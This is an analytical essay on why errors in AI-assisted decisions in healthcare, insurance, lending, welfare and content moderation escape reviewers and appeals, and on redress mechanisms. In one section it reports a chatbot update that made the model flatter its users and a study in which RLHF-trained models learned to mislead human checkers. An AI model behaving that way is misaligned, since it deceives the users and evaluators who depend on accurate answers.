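Errors can get past both a reviewer and an appeal system. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong in a way that harms the person concerned. A reviewer catches 40% of the 500, leaving 300 people with a wrong decision. The 40% rate is lower than the rate at which the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept a correct answer, but within the range for the radiologists. If 10% of the 300 people appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 24 decisions and leave 276 wrong.

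For *E* harmful errors, a reviewer who catches a share *c*, an appeal rate *a* and a success rate *w*, the number left is *E*(1 − *c*)(1 − *aw*). Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

| Change | Harmful errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 276 |
| Every appeal by a wronged person succeeds | 270 |
| 20% appeal instead of 10% | 252 |
| The reviewer catches 60% instead of 40% | 184 |
| The system makes 250 harmful errors instead of 500 | 138 |

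Making appeals fairer does little when so few people appeal. To cut uncorrected errors from 276 to 184 through appeals alone, about 48% of the wronged people would have to appeal, nearly five times as many. Improving the reviewer or the system helps far more, but the organisation has to know that improvement is needed. If it counts only successful appeals, it will find 24 errors in 10,000 decisions, although its reviewer missed 300.

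The reviewer can also introduce mistakes. If the other 9,500 recommendations are correct and the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of them, that creates 190 new mistakes, almost as many as the 200 the reviewer corrected. Some of the new mistakes will favour the person concerned, who is unlikely to appeal.

The example rests on the optimistic assumption that the errors a reviewer misses are easy to prove on appeal. If the reviewer missed them because the file was wrong, the person hearing the appeal may have the same wrong file.

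### Whose feedback reaches the provider?

Halving the system's errors had the largest effect in the example, and reducing errors is usually up to the provider. Providers learn about errors partly from the people who use their products. A company that trains a chatbot may ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The company can also use ratings from ordinary users, and it uses complaints to help decide which faults to investigate.

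This process favours whatever the raters like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to this.

The user of an AI scribe is the doctor. Suppose the provider treats doctors' edits as feedback. It learns about a false diagnosis if the doctor deletes it, but if the doctor signs the note without reading it, the provider may count the note as a success. The patient might not find the diagnosis and tell the clinic until six months later. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report serious incidents to the provider, but somebody at the clinic still has to recognise the problem and pass it on.

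The same thing can happen with software for insurers, employers and welfare agencies. If the staff who use it prefer short, confident recommendations that need little checking, they will rate those more highly. A claimant might have preferred a recommendation with a warning that the evidence was thin, but nobody asks the claimant to rate it. Credit-scoring models usually learn from repayments instead of ratings, but people who were refused credit supply no repayment data.

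Training a model on people's ratings can even make its errors harder to catch if the raters can't tell which answers are correct. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used training on human feedback (RLHF) to teach models to win approval on reading-comprehension and programming tasks, then asked people to check the answers within a few minutes. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading tasks and 18 on the programming tasks.

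That experiment used older models, and developers can avoid some of the problem by rewarding results they can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests. A scribe's provider could compare notes with the recordings. A prediction that a patient will be ready to leave a nursing home in 17 days is harder to check. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient goes home, the provider may record the prediction as correct even if the patient wasn't ready.

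### Are experts still the best verifiers available?

A defender of the AI Act could accept all this and still say that nobody would catch errors better than a trained professional. Several findings support that view. Very experienced radiologists resisted false suggestions much better than inexperienced ones, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI outputs. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt the explanation as their own. Asking patients to judge an AI's reading of their scans would therefore probably make matters worse. Affected people also have an interest in the result, and some will challenge correct decisions.

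But the same Columbia research found that physicians deferred to the AI noticeably more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Many oversight arrangements show reviewers the AI's output first. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own opinion beforehand, but this would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

It is also unclear how much the experts add. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors and AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone. If that is generally true, a hospital can't assume a doctor's review makes the AI's diagnoses safer.

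Studies that use written cases may underestimate doctors, though, because they give the doctor and the AI the same facts. In a clinic, a doctor can also ask the patient questions. The child-protection workers did well partly because they knew things that the algorithm didn't. In medicine, lending and welfare, the affected person is often the best source of such information. The professional should usually still make the decision, since that person's account can be mistaken and somebody has to weigh it against the other evidence. But a professional who sees only the output and the file can't correct a fact that is wrong in both. In London, the false diabetes diagnosis was discovered only when a nurse and the patient talked.

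## What would let affected people, or others acting for them, check decisions?

The London patient learned of his false diagnosis partly because he happened to have a blood test the day after the screening letter arrived. Other ways of checking decisions depend less on luck. Some give the affected person better evidence or a better appeal letter, some bring in a representative or an outside reviewer, and some can begin without a complaint.

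| Mechanism | Who must act first | What they can see | Main cost | Does one success correct other people's cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with altered inputs | Affected person | How the result changes | The test system, and the person's time | Only if somebody compares results |
| AI-written appeal | Affected person or their doctor | The refusal letter and the person's own records | Little or nothing | Rarely |
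| Ombudsman, union or lawyer | Affected person, usually | Whatever the law lets them demand | Public money or legal fees | Sometimes |
| Out-of-court dispute body | Affected person | What the company sends | Little for the person | Not automatically |
| Re-deciding a random sample | Organisation or regulator | The file, and the person's account if anyone asks | Staff time | Yes, if the organisation fixes the cause |
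| Review of similar cases | Organisation, after a reversal | All its own files | Staff time and repayments | Yes |
| Public register of algorithms | Public body | Which systems it uses | Keeping entries up to date | Only indirectly |

The last column matters because an organisation can correct individual cases indefinitely without changing its system, as the Australian government did while a tribunal was rejecting Robodebt debts.

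### Testing a decision with altered inputs

The nurse whose lender recorded the wrong employment date needed to know what the model would have decided with the correct date. Stewart proposes a legal right to find out, which he calls *counterfactual interrogation*. Anyone who received an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. They could change details of their application and see the new score, its margin of uncertainty and how they would rank, but not the model's code or training data. The organisation would have to keep the version that made the decision, and if it did not, the law would presume in the person's favour.

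In his worked example, a hiring system rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, with a score of 0.42. The pass mark is 0.60. She tries four changes:

| Change to her application | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| Older programming tools (J2EE, SOAP) to newer ones (Spring Boot, REST) | 0.69 |

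Under Stewart's proposal, any of these results would give her grounds for appeal:

- a change reverses the decision
- a change moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points
- a change moves her rank by more than 5 points, if she was within 10 points of the pass mark
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for signs of age

The employer would then have to justify the difference even if a recruiter made the final decision, so adding a human reviewer wouldn't remove the right.

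Maria's graduation year and name are her best evidence, because neither should count in judging whether she can do the job. The programming tools are weaker evidence, since an employer may have good reason to want someone who knows newer tools. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should make no difference. He would have regulators list standard ones and let whoever hears the appeal decide the rest.

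Some changes will also move a score by chance. Stewart suggests, from informal testing, that harmless rewording typically moves an applicant by 2 to 5 percentile points, so the five-point trigger for borderline applicants barely exceeds this variation. Each person could run 50 tests, and if one harmless change in 100 moved the rank by more than five points, someone who ran all 50 would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one such change. Whoever hears the appeal should therefore see all the results, including those where nothing happened.

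**Gaming by applicants.** The limit of 50 tests is meant to stop people from working out the whole model. Stewart calculates that 50 tests would cover less than 1% of the possible combinations in a typical system, while a standard check for race, sex, age and disability would need only 10 to 15. But an applicant doesn't need the whole model to game it. Maria now knows that naming newer tools raises her score by 0.27, and could put them on her next application whether or not she has used them. A firm that sells advice on CVs could pool 100 clients' results. Stewart would look for coordinated testing and limit people to ten tests a month across all their applications, but the monthly limit is hard to reconcile with allowing 50 for a single decision.

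For fraud detection, he would let only licensed representatives run the tests, since a real fraudster could use them to learn how to avoid detection. Under that rule, the people Michigan wrongly accused of fraud would have had to find a representative to run the tests for them.

A company could make its test version behave better than the real one, much as carmakers have cheated in emissions tests. Stewart points out that fair housing groups in the United States have tested landlords since 1968 with pairs of applications that differ only in a characteristic such as race. Those testers pose as ordinary applicants so that landlords can't recognise the tests, whereas applications in Maria's system would be labelled as tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run their own unannounced tests, and that companies have to log any difference between how they process tests and real applications.

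The cost would depend on how many people used the right. Stewart notes that Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, equivalent to 4% of the people who use credit, and that organisations in Europe get two to five requests for personal data per 1,000 people. If rejected applicants used the right at similar rates, 10,000 rejections would lead to between 20 and 400 requests. Companies could afford that, but most wrong rejections would go unchecked.

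### Appeals written by AI

Patients can already use AI to contest an insurer's refusal, without a new law. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) lists one free service that writes appeal letters and another, Claimable, that charges about $40. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Counterforce Health, a nonprofit that writes free letters based on the patient's policy and past successful appeals. Counterforce also sends copies to state insurance regulators, which could help them spot a pattern of bad refusals.

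AI can write a persuasive medical case. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 scenarios that physicians had checked. The letters scored above 97% on average, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts, but the models left gaps in six kinds of administrative content. Insurers in the marketplace plans gave administrative reasons for a quarter of their refusals, so a medically excellent letter could still fail. The letters were first requests for approval, not appeals, and nobody sent them to a real insurer.

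Evidence about real appeals is mostly anecdotal. A coordinator at a rheumatology clinic in North Carolina told NBC News that she started getting approvals the same or next day after switching to Counterforce. iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025) describes a patient who lost two appeals for a brand-name medicine, then won a third with an 11-page letter from the same service. That letter went to Pennsylvania's insurance regulator, so having a different reader may have helped her as much as the letter did.

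Claimable reports an 85% success rate, according to IBTimes UK's *Claimable*. That is slightly above the 80.7% of appealed refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned in 2024, with or without AI, and far above the 34% in marketplace plans. We can't tell how much the service improved its customers' chances without knowing which insurers and treatments they were dealing with.

The law professor Jennifer Oliva expects insurers to respond to patients' use of AI by using more of it themselves, according to PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*. She would prefer fewer unlawful refusals in the first place. Longer and better letters won't help if nobody reads them, and *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) notes that some reviewers already give them little attention.

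AI can also discourage appeals. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, discuss tools that predict for doctors which refusals are most likely to be overturned. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses two treatments equally often, but reverses its decision in 80% of appeals over the first and 20% over the second. A tool trained on those results will steer doctors towards appeals over the first, and the insurer will face fewer appeals over the second because it has rejected more of them. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* suggests predicting instead whether a refusal deserves to be overturned under the law or the policy. Regulators could use such a model to decide which appeals to look at first, and to check insurers' reviews.

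Commercial interests will affect which patients get help. PYMNTS reports that Claimable has signed deals with four drugmakers to file appeals on behalf of patients who were refused treatment. A drugmaker has a good reason to pay for appeals over its own medicine but none to pay for appeals over nursing home stays.

### Ombudsmen, unions and lawyers

An AI-written letter still relies on information the patient already has, whereas a representative may be able to demand more. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) lists three main routes for complaints: the courts, public bodies such as regulators and ombudsmen, and the organisation's own complaints process. Even choosing the right one can take legal knowledge.

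Dutch municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city, have unusually good access. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), the city council appoints them to supervise the municipality, which must cooperate with their investigations. An ombudsman who gets ten similar complaints can ask what the cases have in common. Campaign groups can do the same research but can't compel the city to answer.

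Unions and other workers' groups can also compare cases, as the group supporting the Uber drivers did in Amsterdam. Pi and colleagues found that professional and labour groups sometimes object to a system before it has harmed anyone, while individuals usually act only after a loss.

When nobody on the affected person's side can judge the technical evidence, a court can appoint its own expert once someone has brought a case, as the Vienna court did in CK's case. Such an expert could also warn other courts about a fault, which a protective order may stop a defendant's expert from doing.

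A collective claim can correct many cases at once, but only for people inside the group, and Michigan's settlement left some claimants out. Organisations may also try to keep each dispute individual. In Arkansas, the state argued that claimants had to finish the department's own appeals before going to court, but the state's supreme court rejected that argument. Pi and colleagues report that the department gave some claimants back pay while resisting an audit of the algorithm. They list this as one of six common responses to a challenge, along with denying responsibility, denying harm, restricting who can complain, defending the system and withholding information.

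Character.AI, a chatbot company facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the individual cases were resolved. The change could protect other teenagers, but it didn't compensate the families who had sued.

### Dispute bodies for social media

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets social media users ask an independent dispute body to review a platform's decision about whether to remove a post. Platforms use both software and people to make these decisions, and users can challenge them without a lawyer or a court. Hughes, who runs one of the dispute bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* (2026) that the service must be free or charge only a nominal fee, but that platforms don't have to accept the result.

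Most disputes never reach the outside bodies. In the Act's first two years, users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeals, and the platforms reversed about 30%, according to Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the decisions, according to Stieffatre, in *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge 50 million abusive decisions by online platforms*.

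Use of Appeals Centre Europe is growing quickly. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Euronews, 2026). According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), more than half were eligible, and it received nine times as many eligible cases in the last month as in the first. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for posts that platforms had removed and 63% for harmful posts that they had allegedly left up.

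The second group includes people in much the same position as the patients and claimants described earlier. A person attacked in a post can challenge the decision to leave it online, even though they didn't write it. In 1,400 cases about content reported as hate speech, the centre overturned 70% of the decisions to leave it up. As with insurance appeals, these figures cover only disputed decisions, so they don't show how often platforms are wrong overall. They also don't separate decisions made by software from those made by people.

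The centre can judge only what platforms send it. In the period covered by its first report, November 2024 to August 2025, YouTube sent no content, and the centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, according to Dawn. When a platform provided no details, the centre often ruled for the user. These default rulings pressure platforms to cooperate, but they don't show that the original decisions were wrong.

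Winning may not change anything either. RTÉ reports that platforms rejected or ignored many of the centre's rulings on harmful content and left most of that content online. It also reports that the centre lacks consistent data on what platforms do after it rules. A binding decision would be better but isn't always enough. Clearview AI has largely avoided paying fines from several European regulators by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

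*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, proposes stronger incentives for platforms to take part in dispute settlement, and feedback loops between the dispute bodies and the platforms. For instance, a platform that lost a case over a particular slur could search for other posts that used it in the same way. Without such feedback, every user has to complain separately.

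### Checking a random sample

All these routes depend on somebody noticing a problem. An organisation can instead choose decisions at random, including favourable ones, and have someone decide them again. Suppose a welfare agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 3% of them are wrong. In a random sample of 500, its reviewers should expect to find about 15 errors. If they find exactly 15, the 95% interval is roughly

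0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 500), or 1.5% to 4.5%.

The agency would know that between 1,500 and 4,500 people had probably received a wrong decision, even if none of them had complained. A sample of 2,000 would halve the width of that range but take four times as much work.

The result is only as reliable as the second decision. The reviewer shouldn't see the AI's output or the original decision, since either could influence their judgment. The reviewer should also contact the person concerned, because a reviewer who has only the original file will repeat any mistake in it. If each case takes an hour, 500 cases will take one full-time employee about three months.

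Reviewers make mistakes too. If they caught all 15 errors but also wrongly objected to 2% of the 485 correct decisions, they would report about 25 errors, and the agency would estimate an error rate of 5% instead of 3%. A second reviewer could examine just those 25 cases.

A random sample can also miss errors that affect a small group. If 2% of claimants have a rare disability, a sample of 500 will include about ten of them. Even if a fifth of the decisions about this group are wrong, there is roughly a one in nine chance that all ten sampled decisions will be right. The agency would need to sample more heavily from groups it has reason to worry about.

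Sampling works best where there are rules and facts to check. A reviewer could find out how long the nurse has been in her job and whether the lender followed its own policy, but not whether she would have repaid the loan. In medicine, sampling can find patients who were wrongly given the all-clear.

An organisation that profits from wrong refusals has little reason to pay for any of this. A regulator may have to require sampling or do it itself, as the US health department's inspector general did with Medicare Advantage refusals.

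### Correcting everyone's case

By checking its sample, the agency would correct about 15 of the 3,000 wrong decisions. To find the rest, it would have to work out what caused each error in the sample and look for other decisions affected by the same cause. It should do the same after a successful appeal.

Checking decisions on behalf of the people affected is easiest when the error comes from a faulty rule, because the affected cases can be found even if the claimants don't know that anything went wrong. Michigan could look for cases in which its program had averaged a claimant's wages. Arkansas could look for claimants with cerebral palsy, whose condition its software had miscoded, then correct the code and recalculate their hours of care.

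Machine learning makes decisions harder to check. If a lender retrains its model after finding a fault, some applicants' results will change for reasons unrelated to the fault, because equally good models give some people different results. A changed result alone therefore wouldn't prove that the first decision was wrong.

A duty to review similar cases could also give an agency more reason to fight an appeal, or to settle it quietly before anyone rules on it, if losing would mean reopening 5,000 files. The duty should therefore also apply to settlements and voluntary corrections. Some reviews will find people who received too much. Unless the law limits what the agency can reclaim from them, claimants may be afraid to support a review.

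### Public registers of algorithms

A register lists the algorithms that a public body uses. De Troya and colleagues studied the register of a Dutch city they don't name, which describes 18 systems in use and two retired ones. One system in use, Avola, applies written welfare rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. Its entry lists the data it uses, the laws behind it, the caseworker's role and how to complain.

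A claimant who reads the entry can learn that software may have helped with the decision, but not what it did in their case. The study brought together eight people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map how the system worked. They identified dangers they could not have seen from the register alone, including wrongful refusals and people being unable to contest them. The study can't show how common these problems are, because it had so few participants and none were claimants or developers.

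The register may be more useful to specialists than to the public. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform, and critics have suggested writing registers for watchdogs and oversight bodies instead. An ombudsman with several puzzling complaints could use one to check whether the same system was involved in all of them. Registers can also benefit the city itself, because staff have to find out which algorithms it uses before listing them.

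### Who uses appeals, and who gets left behind?

People who challenge AI want different things. In the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, individuals often sought compensation or the return of what they had lost. Others wanted the organisation to change its system, or objected to using AI for a purpose such as public surveillance, however accurate. An appeal against a single decision can satisfy only the first group.

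Surveys can reach people whose disputes never became public. In a survey Unell cites of more than 4,500 working-age Americans with private health insurance, 21% said that they or a family member had been refused coverage in the past year. About half of those had appealed, whereas people in marketplace plans appealed only 0.3% of refused claims. The survey figure may be higher because people remember an expensive refusal and forget a duplicate bill. Some who appealed said that while they waited, their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to debt collectors, so appealing can be risky for people without savings.

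Pi and Proctor argue that many marginalised people lack the time, money and expertise to seek redress, even though they are more likely to be harmed. Stewart's survey of legal cases fits this concern. Government agencies got at least some access to evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with a private lawyer or no lawyer got it in 23 of 32. Individual rights could therefore widen the gap between people who can use them and those who can't.

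Suppose two groups each suffer 100 wrong decisions. People in the first group appeal 40% of them, and people in the second appeal 5%. In both groups, 80% of appeals succeed, and half the errors come from one shared fault.

| | Errors left in the first group | Errors left in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| No right to appeal | 100 | 100 |
| Individual appeals only | 68 | 96 |
| Appeals, plus correcting everyone affected by the shared fault | 34 | 48 |

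With individual appeals alone, the first group gains eight times as much as the second. But the second group is still slightly better off than it would be without appeals, so abolishing the right to appeal would make the groups more equal only by leaving more errors uncorrected. If the agency also corrects everyone affected by the shared fault, the second group benefits from appeals its members never made, and the gap between the groups falls from 28 errors to 14.

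Stewart would also make his proposed right easier to use. For the most serious kinds of decision, the organisation would run the standard tests on request and explain the results in plain language. Publicly funded services would help with harder cases. He concedes that many people would still need professional help. They would also have to know that there was a decision to question.
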